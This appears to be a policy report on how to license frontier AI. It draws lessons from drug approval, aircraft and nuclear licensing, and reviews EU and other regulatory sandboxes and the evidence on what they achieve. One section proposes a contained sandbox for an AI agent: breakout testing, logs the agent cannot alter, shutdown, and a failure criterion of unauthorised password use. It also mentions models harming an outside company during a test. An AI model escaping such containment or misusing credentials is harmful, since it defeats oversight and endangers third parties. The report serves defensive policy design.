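
Since 1992 the FDA has also approved some drugs for serious conditions on weaker evidence. The company shows that the drug improves a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It can then sell the drug while running a further trial to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. This is the closest precedent for releasing an AI model on condition that the developer supplies more evidence later.

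How often the further trials confirm a benefit depends on what counts as confirmation. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 accelerated cancer approvals for more than five years. The FDA had converted 63 per cent of them to regular approval and 22 per cent had been withdrawn, but only 43 per cent had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial. The FDA often accepts another surrogate measure as confirmation, so a drug can win regular approval without showing either benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 102 confirmatory trials of drugs approved between 1992 and 2022 and finds a survival benefit in a third of the trials.

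A drug that never shows a survival benefit may still help patients in other ways, and a few early approvals did a great deal of good. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated what older Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance programme, gained from 90 accelerated approvals between 2012 and 2020. It used insurance claims to estimate who took each drug early, and trial results to estimate how much longer those patients lived. About 179,000 patients gained some 76,000 years of life in total, at an extra cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68 per cent of the gain. More than half of the patients took drugs for uses with no proven survival benefit.

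Companies have less reason to finish confirmatory trials quickly once they can sell the drug. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* covers 38 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017. By the end of 2020, 16 lacked standard approval, and companies had not finished the confirmatory trials for nine of those. Withdrawal can be slow even after a trial fails. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the company fought to keep the drug on sale, and the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023.

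Congress has since let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and has made that approval simpler to withdraw. Both changes would suit a limited release of an AI model, but the deadlines would have to be much shorter, because four years is too long for a dispute over a failed drug and longer than most frontier models stay in use.

### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

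Before an airline can fly a new kind of airliner, the manufacturer needs a type certificate from the FAA, which confirms that the design meets the agency's safety standards. It also needs a production certificate to build copies of that design. Flying has become extremely safe under this system, but nobody can say how much certification contributed. Engines, pilot training and accident investigation also improved, and there is no fleet of uncertified airliners to compare against.

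The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every design, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. Boeing's "authorized representatives" acted for the FAA while checking their own employer's work. The 737 MAX, certified in March 2017, was the 12th variation on a design from 1967. Its larger engines affected its handling, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

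*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of how the checks failed. In 2016 one of the authorized representatives raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data. He did not tell the FAA, and no rule required him to. One of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but Boeing did not have to disclose the test and did not do so. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives reported "undue pressure".

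More FAA staff would not have solved everything. The committee found that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the fleet only after the second crash.

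Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, reached similar conclusions about delegation in 2021. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the system did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 of the OIG's recommendations, but two were still open in June 2026, including one to update the rule on certifying changes to existing aircraft.

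That rule matters for AI because developers also build new models from old ones. A regulator that examines only what has changed may miss how the change affects the rest of the system. Delegating oversight to companies is also more tempting in AI than in aviation because the companies have so much of the expertise. In 2020 Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and made it an offence to interfere with employees who act for the FAA. An AI licensing law could include both protections from the start.

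### What nuclear licensing cost

For decades, an American company needed one licence to build a nuclear power station and another to run it. The second decision let the regulator inspect the finished plant, but the owner had to pay for construction before knowing whether it could sell any electricity. Builders started work on the Shoreham plant near New York in 1973. After the Three Mile Island accident, the state and county refused to help plan an evacuation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) granted a full operating licence in 1989, but by then the owner had agreed to close the plant, which had cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially.

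In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined licence for building and running a plant. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for one in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. The two reactors were completed in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion instead of the expected $14 billion. Designers of new reactors also spend heavily before construction starts. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its first application for design certification.

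Critics of the NRC blame it for the collapse in construction. After Three Mile Island in 1979, it ordered many changes to half-built plants, and the owners paid interest on their loans while builders redid the work. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that construction costs fell in South Korea, so rising costs are not inevitable. But South Korea also licenses its reactors, and it differs from the United States in other ways, such as building the same few designs repeatedly.

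The timing also suggests that regulation was only part of the cause. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, the years before the accident. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and borrowing was becoming expensive. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attributed more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers. Safety rules explained only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors. This does not settle the dispute, because some of the extra supervision may have been a response to regulation.

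The containment building is also the best argument for nuclear licensing. The licensed reactor at Three Mile Island had been in commercial operation for only three months when part of its core melted. The licensing review had failed to prevent the accident, but the building that the rules required kept most of the radioactive material inside. Mark and Scher suggest that AI developers should similarly have to cut dangerous systems off from outside networks and prevent anyone from copying a model out. These protections are useful even if the regulator has misjudged the model.

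### How far the comparison holds

No regulator can list everything a general-purpose model will do, since it may be writing a wedding speech for one user and running a company's computers for another. Airliners and drugs have more clearly defined uses. An airliner carries people between airports, and engineers know a great deal about how metal cracks and engines fail. A drug's label names a disease and a dose. Drugs are also used in ways their labels don't cover, and American doctors write roughly a fifth of prescriptions for uses that the FDA has not approved. But a patient usually needs a doctor to get a drug, whereas anyone can type a request into a chatbot.

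Trials are also better at finding common harms than rare ones. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, the chance that a trial of 3,000 people misses it completely is:

(1 − 1/1,000)^3,000 = 0.05, or 5 per cent

Suppose one request in 100 million leads a model to do something catastrophic, and customers send a million requests during a limited release. The chance of seeing no catastrophe is 99 per cent, so a regulator would learn almost nothing about that danger from a clean record. Serious nuclear accidents are also too rare for engineers to estimate the risk by counting them. Engineers instead use the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but nobody has comparable figures for the parts of a neural network.

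AI models can also change faster than regulators have licensed aircraft and reactors. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012 and waited five years, and the Vogtle licence took almost four. An AI developer may replace a model within months and alter it several times before replacing it. Yearly renewal would come too late for many of these changes, so a licence would also have to specify which ones require new tests.

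The experience with accelerated approval still applies to AI, because it concerns the incentives of companies that are already selling a product. A regulator that allows a model's release on incomplete evidence should set an expiry date, so that permission lapses unless the developer delivers the missing results. Makena's approval had no such date, so the FDA had to fight to end it.

The 737 MAX is a warning to any AI regulator that expects to rely on developers' own staff. Those staff need a legal duty to report serious concerns directly to the regulator. The regulator also needs engineers who can repeat the most important tests themselves, and managers who will back those engineers when the developer objects.

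## How regulatory sandboxes work

A regulator that knows too little about a product to license it can first watch a supervised trial. The EU has some of the most detailed rules for such trials of AI. Its AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with other states. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July and extended the deadline by a year, to 2 August 2027. The main rules are in Articles 57 to 61 of the Act and in Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, which the Commission adopted on 10 November 2026.

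### One firm's path through an EU sandbox

Suppose a 12-person company in Lisbon has built a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, using a language model it rents from a larger firm. The EU AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk, so their makers will have to meet requirements including data quality and human oversight. These duties begin on 2 December 2027, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The company does not know what counts as human oversight when a recruiter looks at only the top 20 of 900 applicants.

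The company applies to the Portuguese sandbox. To be eligible, it has to show that its tool is not yet on the market or has changed substantially since it went on sale, according to Newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek press report on the new regulation. Officials then compare the eligible projects. Under the regulation's recitals, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487 av 10. november 2026* (2026), they should consider how difficult the legal question is, how much the authority and the industry could learn from it, how new the system is and whether it would benefit the public. The company's question about oversight should help its application, because every maker of recruitment software will face the same question.

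Officials can consider their own workload, so they may turn away a firm that meets the criteria. *Article 58*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives them three months to decide. A rejected firm is entitled to reasons and can appeal. Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing, while authorities can charge larger ones what the service costs.

Once admitted, the company agrees a sandbox plan with the authority, setting out the trial's aims, methods, timetable and safeguards. The Act requires the trial's length to suit the project but sets no maximum, and the authority can extend it. Because job applications contain personal data, the data protection authority must help supervise the trial.

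The company wants to start with 5,000 old job applications. Article 59, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER VI*, lets firms in a sandbox reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only for systems that serve a substantial public interest in fields such as health, energy or transport. A commercial recruitment tool probably would not qualify, so the company would need another legal basis to use the applications.

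Next, three employers try the tool on real vacancies. Articles 60 and 61 regulate such tests outside a sandbox and are a guide to what the plan should contain. Under them, applicants must give informed consent and be able to withdraw, and the employers must be able to disregard or reverse the tool's output. The plan might also have a recruiter read every application, so that nobody misses an interview because of a bad ranking.

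If the authority notices that the tool marks down women who have taken career breaks, the company has to fix this. If it can't, the authority can suspend the test or remove the company from the sandbox, and must inform the AI Office.

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, the results and the lessons. The company can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed. The public sees the report only if both sides agree to publish it, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*.

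### What the exit report is worth

Before selling a high-risk system, a company must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. If the company follows an official European standard, the law presumes that the system meets the requirements that standard covers. A sandbox exit report has less legal effect because, according to the implementing regulation's recitals, leaving a sandbox is not an approval and creates no presumption of conformity.

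Inspectors and notified bodies (organisations that governments appoint to check products) must nevertheless take the report "positively into account", to speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". If a firm has an AI medical device, for example, a notified body might accept some of the sandbox's test results instead of asking for new ones. The Lisbon company gains less, because the Act lets makers of recruitment tools carry out the assessment themselves, without a notified body. The report would still be useful evidence if an inspector later questioned the tool.

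The timetable also makes the sandbox less attractive. If Portugal opened its sandbox on the last permitted day, the company might not get an answer until 2 November 2027, even if it applied at once. Its new duties would begin a month later. It could instead start selling the tool that November. According to The Legal 500, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A firm that mainly wants to avoid the rules can therefore do so more easily by launching early than by joining a sandbox. This problem will fade after 2027, and countries can open their sandboxes before the deadline.

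### Which fines are waived

A company that keeps to its sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act for what it does in the sandbox. Fines under another law are waived only if the authority responsible for that law took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance on how to comply. If the data protection authority did both, it could not fine the Lisbon company for breaching data protection law, but an equality regulator that had no part in the trial could still fine the company for breaching equality law.

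The company remains liable for any damage to other people. A job candidate rejected because the tool discriminated against her could sue, even if officials had approved every step of the trial.

The waiver is worth much more to large companies than to small ones. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small firms the lower figure applies. With a turnover of €2 million, the Lisbon company would risk at most €60,000. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk up to €300 million, but it has lower priority for a place in the sandbox.

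The waiver does not suspend the underlying rules, and the authority can still order corrections. EU governments have been more flexible about sandboxes in general. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a recommendation on common principles for them. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) calls the proposal a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The principles, which member states agreed in December, allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*. But the recommendation is not binding and cannot add exemptions to the AI Act.

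### Can a frontier developer use the AI Office's sandbox?

Under the amended Act, the AI Office "may" also set up an EU-level sandbox, but it is not required to. CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave the Commission's proposed start as "from 2028 onwards", but the final article contains no start date. The new sandbox provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*, so the Office does not have to wait until 2028.

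The sandbox would be open to the AI systems that the Office supervises, which fall into two groups:

- systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, or by another company in the same group;
- systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

The first group has exceptions. National authorities keep control of AI in critical infrastructure, in the courts and in regulated products such as medical devices. They also keep control of some systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

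A frontier developer could therefore bring a product into the sandbox, but not the model underneath it. OpenAI, for example, could apply to test a new version of ChatGPT that books doctors' appointments, because ChatGPT is a system built on its models. It could not use the sandbox to check whether the model's safeguards against biological weapons met the Act's duties on systemic risk, and would have to discuss that with the AI Office as an ordinary supervised company. Start-ups and other smaller firms would also have priority over OpenAI.

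The fine waiver refers to infringements "of this Regulation", which includes the duties on models, so a developer might argue that a trial of its chatbot also protected it from fines over the model. The argument looks weak, because the plan and the guidance would concern only the chatbot. The Office could prevent such a dispute by stating in each plan which duties the waiver covers.

### Sandboxes that offer computing power, research or waivers

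The EU's sandboxes mostly help firms comply with rules that already exist. Other programmes with the same name do different jobs.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) launched its Supercharged Sandbox with Nvidia in 2025 for financial firms in the early stages of experimenting with AI. Firms get computing power, software, data and advice from the regulator. They do not serve real customers in the sandbox, so the FCA does not need to relax any rules. The programme can help, for example, a small firm that has a good idea for detecting fraud but lacks suitable chips or data to test it.

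The AI Airlock, run by Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, examines how to regulate products that existing methods do not suit. Its pilot included a Philips tool that drafts the summary of a radiology report. A conventional test can check whether software finds a tumour, but a written summary can also be wrong because it omits a finding or invents one. The MHRA and Philips had to work out how to measure such errors, so the regulator learned from the pilot as well as the company.

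The MHRA is expanding the Airlock, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). The government has also accepted all 44 recommendations of a commission on AI in healthcare, which include staged authorisations. The Airlock could help the MHRA decide what evidence to require at each stage.

American programmes mainly offer waivers. A 2024 law lets Utah's AI office agree to reduce penalties or relax state rules for a company while the company tests a product. In January 2026 the state announced a trial in which software from Doctronic, a start-up, renews certain prescriptions without a doctor's decision. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the software then works without that check. Texas has had a similar programme since January 2026. It can waive state licence requirements and other rules during a test, but not the bans in the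 state's AI law, such as the one on developing AI to encourage self-harm.

| Programme | What a firm gets | Effect on the rules | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI sandboxes | Guidance, supervised tests and an exit report | Rules stay in force; some fines waived | Set in each plan |
| FCA Supercharged Sandbox | Computing power, data and advice | None | A few months |
| MHRA AI Airlock | Joint research on how to test a product | None | Set for each phase |
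| Utah | An agreement on particular state rules | Penalties reduced or rules relaxed | 12 months, with one extension of 12 |
| Texas | Permission to test without certain licences | Some state rules suspended | 36 months, with extensions possible |
| SANDBOX Act (US bill) | A waiver of federal rules | Rules suspended or changed | Two years, renewable up to ten |

Britain has also considered waivers. In October 2025 the government proposed an AI Growth Lab, in which firms in several industries could test AI while officials suspended or changed particular rules. In a call for evidence, the government asked whether ministers or existing regulators should run the Lab, and whether it should be able to make successful changes permanent. The Lab was still a proposal when the call closed on 2 January 2026. Parliament would have to pass a law before officials could suspend rules set by statute.

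### The dispute over the SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. Under the bill, a company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) for a waiver from a specific federal rule, describing its product's benefits and risks and how it planned to limit those risks. OSTP would pass the application to the agency that enforces the rule. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to OSTP's director, who could overrule it. An agency that missed its deadline, normally 90 days, would count as having no objection.

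Supporters argue that many federal rules predate modern AI and assume a person does the work. They say an agency may defend such a rule out of habit, or ignore a start-up's request for years, so someone outside the agency must be able to force a decision. They also point out that companies would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours and that consumers could still sue for damages.

Critics such as Public Citizen, a consumer group, object that the bill would turn the public into test subjects. They worry most about the power to overrule agencies. If the FDA refused to waive a rule on medical software, the final decision would go to a White House office where few people know how such software injures patients. The office's director also works for the president, which makes it easier for a politically connected company to get its way.

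The two sides also disagree about how a waiver should end. It would last two years, and OSTP could renew it four times, for up to ten years in total. Supporters see this as time to collect evidence. Each year, OSTP would report that evidence to Congress and list the rules it thought Congress should change or repeal. Congress could then act through a faster procedure than usual. Critics reply that ten years is too long for an exemption to count as a test. A company that had built its business on the waiver would also lobby hard to keep it, much as the maker of Makena fought to keep its drug on sale.

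The supporters are right that agencies should not be able to block an application by ignoring it. But OSTP could require a reasoned answer by a fixed date without having the power to overrule it. A missed deadline should not count as consent for a risky product, either in a sandbox or at the later gates of a staged licence. Utah's limit of two years in total, including any renewal, makes a sandbox more like an experiment. If a product needs longer, the company could be asked to show what it has learned so far.

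### Why frontier models fit badly

All these programmes were designed mainly for applications, and a frontier model differs from an application in ways that undermine the design.

A sandbox for frontier AI may have no rule to waive. A start-up that wants to renew prescriptions by computer needs relief from a law that reserves the job for doctors. But a frontier developer in the United States needs no federal licence to release a model, so the SANDBOX Act would give it little it does not already have. The bill covers only federal rules, so it would not waive California's SB 53. The EU does have rules for frontier models, but they require developers to assess and limit severe risks, and waiving them would remove the evidence a supervisor most needs.

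A staged licence would make sandboxes more attractive to developers, because they could not otherwise release a model even to a few customers. The limited release in the six-gate design is in effect a mandatory regulatory sandbox.

Sandboxes also control risk by limiting the size of a trial. Suppose a payment app has 300 test customers who can each keep up to €500 in it. The most they can lose directly is:

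300 × €500 = €150,000

The regulator can make the firm set that sum aside before the trial starts. This calculation does not work for a frontier model, because the harm does not depend on the number of customers. One user could get help with a cyberattack on a hospital, harming patients who never agreed to take part in the trial. In the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI's models harmed an outside company during a test that had no customers.

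A supervisor can limit an application to one purpose, such as ranking job candidates, and check how well it does that. If a sandbox plan restricts a general-purpose model to one task, officials learn little about the model's other uses, but if the plan allows every task, they cannot agree on safeguards for each one in advance.

Sandboxes for frontier models also differ in who learns from whom. The Lisbon company joins a sandbox because the authority understands the law better than it does. With a frontier model, officials need to learn how the model works, and the developer may be the only organisation that can teach them. It can choose which results and explanations to give them. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired people who can check a developer's claims, but most of the 27 EU countries will struggle to recruit a similar team for a national sandbox.

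Lessons from a frontier AI sandbox are also harder to share. A financial regulator can publish what it learned from 20 start-ups without identifying any of them. Because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, readers would quickly guess which one a report described, so developers would have more reason to oppose publication.

These objections apply much less to products built on frontier models. Doctronic's software has a defined job, a rule that blocks it and doctors who can recognise its mistakes. The AI Airlock's approach also transfers better than the others, because it assumes the regulator does not yet know how to test the product.

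### What a frontier sandbox would need

No government has published a full design for a frontier sandbox, so this example describes one possible version. Suppose a developer has a new agent that can read a user's email, shop online and write software. The regulator wants to know whether the public can safely give the agent access to their accounts.

The two sides should write down that question, and the results that would count as failure, before the trial starts. Otherwise the developer can point to whatever went well. For example, they might agree to end the trial if the agent ever uses a password without permission.

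The agent would start in an isolated test environment with imitation shops, banks and email accounts. Before the agent was placed there, an outside team would try to break out of the environment, to find mistakes like the one in Meta's test set-up. A separate computer that the agent could not alter would record everything it did, and both officials and the developer's staff could shut the agent down.

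If the agent passed, 200 adult volunteers could use it with prepaid cards holding €50 each. This would limit their direct spending losses to €10,000 in total, but not the damage from a cyberattack. The agent should therefore be able to reach only approved websites whose owners had agreed to take part. This restriction would make the trial less realistic, but the supervisor could gradually add more sites as the evidence improved.

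Officials would need the complete records, access to the model, and enough engineers and computing power to run their own tests. If the developer ran every test and presented the results, officials would see little more than what it chose to show them. The developer should pay the cost, as larger firms in the EU can already be required to do, but the regulator should choose the testers.

The developer also needs a reason to be honest. The law could waive fines for breaches the developer reports within, say, 24 hours, but keep them for breaches it hides. The developer would remain liable for damage, as in the EU. Results from the sandbox could count towards a later decision on release, provided the report listed any untested abilities.

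Permission should expire on a fixed date, and any extension should require new evidence. If the developer planned to publish the model's weights, the weights would have to stay on controlled computers until the regulator had decided about publication. Agents with certain abilities should never reach the volunteer stage. If an agent could design a pathogen, for example, letting 200 volunteers use it would add danger, and the regulator would learn little that specialists could not find out by testing it in isolation.

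A developer that expected to fail would not volunteer for a sandbox. The regulator would therefore still need the power to demand information from developers that stayed out, and to stop a release if that information was alarming enough.

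## What sandboxes have been shown to achieve

Governments had opened 73 financial sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021 (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*). A sandbox might help the firms that join it, teach the regulator something or protect the public. Researchers have mostly studied whether sandboxes help firms, probably because investment is easier to count than frauds or injuries that never happened.

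### Whether firms benefit

*Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study, covers the FCA's original sandbox for financial start-ups. Each firm got a case officer and tested its product on a limited number of customers for six months. The FCA accepted 118 firms in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. The researchers found 106 of them in a database of investment deals. They excluded large companies such as HSBC and firms with missing information, which left 56 to analyse.

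The FCA chose firms with innovative products, and investors might have funded those firms anyway. The researchers therefore compared firms that had already entered the sandbox with firms that would enter later. For example, they could compare a firm from the 2016 group with one from the 2019 group during 2017 and 2018, when only the first had been in the sandbox. The FCA eventually accepted both, so a difference in their funding is less likely to come from a difference in quality.

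Firms in the study raised about 15 per cent more capital, or $700,000, after entering a sandbox. Their chance of raising any capital in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, which is about half the average of 6.1 per cent.

The $700,000 is probably too high for a typical firm, because it is 15 per cent of the average deal, $4.7 million, and a few very large deals pull that average up. The 15 per cent is also hard to interpret. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logarithms, which makes the estimate depend partly on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. They report that other methods gave similar results, but the change in the chance of raising capital is easier to understand.

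Cornelli and colleagues checked for selection in several ways. The five groups were mostly similar in age, location and other characteristics, and firms did not start raising more money before they entered. The researchers also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 that never joined, based on age, industry, location, stage of business and chief executive's gender, and again found an increase of about 15 per cent.

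Neither comparison rules out a coincidence of timing. A start-up may apply to a sandbox because it is about to launch a product, when it would be looking for investors anyway. Rejected applicants with similar plans would have been a better comparison group, but the study did not identify any.

Hellmann and his co-authors studied the same sandbox and found no benefit to participants after entry. They paired 38 sandbox firms with 38 others of the same age and industry. The sandbox firms raised capital in 17 per cent of quarters and the others in 13 per cent, but the sandbox firms' rate fell from 20 per cent before entry to 16 per cent afterwards. In a separate comparison of company accounts, sandbox firms had about twice as many employees as the others, but did not grow significantly faster after entry. The FCA seems to have admitted firms that were already stronger, which would explain these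 differences.

This result is weaker evidence against the sandbox than it looks, because the study had so few firms that it could easily have missed a real benefit. After adjusting for industry and date, Hellmann and colleagues estimate that entry changed a firm's chance of raising capital by −1.4 percentage points. The margin of error runs from about −8 to +6 points, which includes the 3.1-point gain in the other study.

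They also found that when a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups formed in the same industry two or three quarters later. Other firms may have copied an approach that the FCA had accepted, or all the firms may have noticed the same opportunity. If the sandbox did help outsiders, comparing participants with other firms in their industry would understate its benefits.

South Korea's figures are much larger but are weaker evidence of what sandboxes achieve, because they include any investment and jobs that firms would have gained without an exemption. Koo's *4 Years of Regulatory Sandbox Attracting 10.5 Trillion KRW Investment* reports the government's claim that 860 projects with exemptions attracted 10.5 trillion won (roughly $8 billion) and created about 11,000 jobs.

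### Official approval or a better product

Critics suspect that sandboxes mainly signal a regulator's approval to investors and do little to improve a firm's product. The timing of funding supports this view. In the study by Cornelli and colleagues, funding rose in the first quarter after firms entered the sandbox. The six-month test was still under way, so investors could not have been responding to the final results. The effect peaked in the third quarter and faded after about two years. It was strongest for small, young firms. First-time and foreign investors, who usually know least about a firm, also became more common.

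Some of the benefit seems to come from practical help. Firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in financial law, which suggests that case officers gave the other firms legal knowledge they lacked. The researchers reject publicity as the only explanation, because it should help every firm equally. But they concede in a footnote that publicity might help obscure firms most, so they can't rule out this explanation completely.

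*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, adds that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and took out more patents than comparable firms. Better products could explain this, but so could the extra money, which helps a firm stay in business and pay for patent lawyers. None of these studies tested whether the products worked better or lost customers less money. The evidence therefore supports the claim about signalling but does not rule out that sandboxes improve products.

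Taking part in a sandbox is a useful signal to investors or customers if the regulator has checked what they care about. Firms in the AI Airlock, a sandbox run by the British medicines regulator (MHRA), told evaluators that taking part had raised their public profile and brought "enhanced legitimacy". But according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the regulator's staff had not reviewed the firms' technical files or seen the data used for testing. They considered this appropriate because the pilot was meant to find problems with regulation, not to approve products.

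### What regulators learned

The Airlock pilot received 40 applications, and four firms completed it. One of them, Newton's Tree, makes a system that monitors how medical AI performs in use. The company reviewed 180 reports at two hospitals and found that clinicians at one hospital were relying too much on an AI tool, partly because they were tired and short of time. The MHRA would have struggled to learn this from a company's paperwork.

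Another firm, AutoMedica, tested a chatbot that bases its answers on official clinical guidelines. Its answers to 436 medical questions contained no fabrications, whereas a baseline model's contained 23. The MHRA's report recommended that guidance encourage this technique. The result is promising, but a chatbot that fabricates something in one answer in 150 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of answering all 436 questions without a fabrication.

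In the Philips case, the MHRA learned mostly which questions to ask, because the pilot ended before anyone had assessed the clinical accuracy of the radiology summaries that the company's tool wrote.

Seven of 51 applicants took part in the second phase of the AI Airlock, which ended in March 2026. One lesson was that human checks can weaken over time, because people stop looking closely at a system that is usually right. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) recommends new guidance on several subjects, including how far a company may update a device under a plan agreed in advance. Outside evaluators found that participants liked the programme but complained most consistently that it had not yet produced clear guidance or policy changes. When the MHRA updated the report in July 2026, more than two years after the Airlock began, it still described the recommended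 guidance as work to be done. The Airlock may influence policy indirectly, because it shared its findings with the healthcare commission whose recommendations the government has accepted.

Spain has moved faster, opening its sandbox in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems. That December, the national AI agency published guidelines on complying with the AI Act. In *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) credits the sandbox with making the guidelines possible. But the agency would have needed to explain a new law anyway, and the briefing gives no example of advice that changed because of a trial. It will also be hard to tell whether the guidelines work until the high-risk duties begin.

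Norway's data protection authority has used its sandbox to find gaps in the law. In one project, the national welfare agency wanted a tool to predict how long people would be on sick leave. The authority concluded that the agency could probably use the tool to support its decisions, but it was less clear that the law let the agency train the tool on people's records. The authority reached this conclusion without relaxing any rules. Other public bodies can use it, and lawmakers know which rule to clarify.

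South Korea offers a rare count of the rule changes that sandboxes have led to. In the first three years of its programme, the government granted more than 600 exemptions, and 129 of them, about one in five, led to regulatory improvements, according to Smart City Korea's *What has changed in our daily life in the regulatory sandbox*. The government produced these figures itself, and they may count minor clarifications the same as new laws.

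The rest of the EU has had little chance to learn from AI sandboxes. In the August 2025 survey used in Marcelin's April 2026 briefing, Spain was the only member state with a working sandbox. Five others were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced their plans. There was still only one in May 2026, when negotiators agreed to postpone the deadline, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). That may have changed since, because several other countries were preparing to open theirs. Data protection authorities in France and Denmark also run sandboxes that deal with AI, but under different laws.

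### Whether sandboxes protect the public

No published study appears to have measured how much harm a sandbox prevented. Cornelli and his co-authors wrote in 2020 that it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers, and their later work on firm survival and patents does not measure those effects.

The closest thing to a measure of harm comes from Utah, where the state's Supreme Court opened a sandbox for legal services in 2020. The sandbox lets companies and charities apply for waivers of the rules on who may practise law. By June 2022 they had delivered about 23,000 services and received 11 complaints. Six complaints concerned possible harm, or one for every 3,892 services, according to Above the Law's *Legal Reforms In Utah & Arizona Made Law Better* (2022). The other five were about matters such as a provider's tone. A Stanford study found that the new providers did not attract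 substantially more complaints than lawyers do, according to LawNext's *Comprehensive Study of Regulatory Reform Finds It Is Driving Substantial Innovation* (2022).

These figures are reassuring about serious, obvious harm, but much harm never leads to a complaint. A tenant who gets bad advice and loses her home may never find out that she had a good defence. The new providers' clients and cases may also differ from those of ordinary lawyers. The figures count only harm that people reported under the sandbox, so they don't show how much harm its supervision prevented.

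Utah did arrange an outside evaluation of its sandbox, covering August 2020 to February 2025. The evaluator is IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver. In its *Utah Sandbox Evaluation*, IAALS describes itself as an independent third party, but the sandbox follows a model that IAALS published in 2019, so an evaluator with no part in the design would be more convincing.

### How to run a better evaluation

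Popular sandboxes could produce much better evidence at little extra cost. The second phase of the Airlock had more than seven applicants for every place. A regulator with that many applicants could reject the unsuitable ones and then choose among the rest by lottery. The firms that lost would be a fair comparison group, because only luck would separate them from the winners. If a lottery seemed too arbitrary, the regulator could eventually admit every suitable firm but draw lots to decide who went first. Drawing lots for the order would also avoid the timing problem in the British study.

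The regulator should publish the outcomes it will measure before the trial starts, so that nobody can choose the most flattering ones later. For software that reads X-rays, the main outcome might be the share of serious errors on a fresh set of scans, measured before the sandbox and a year after it. Investment could be a secondary outcome. Outsiders should test both groups of firms the same way, without knowing which had been in the sandbox. Otherwise the sandbox firms might look more dangerous because officials had watched them more closely.

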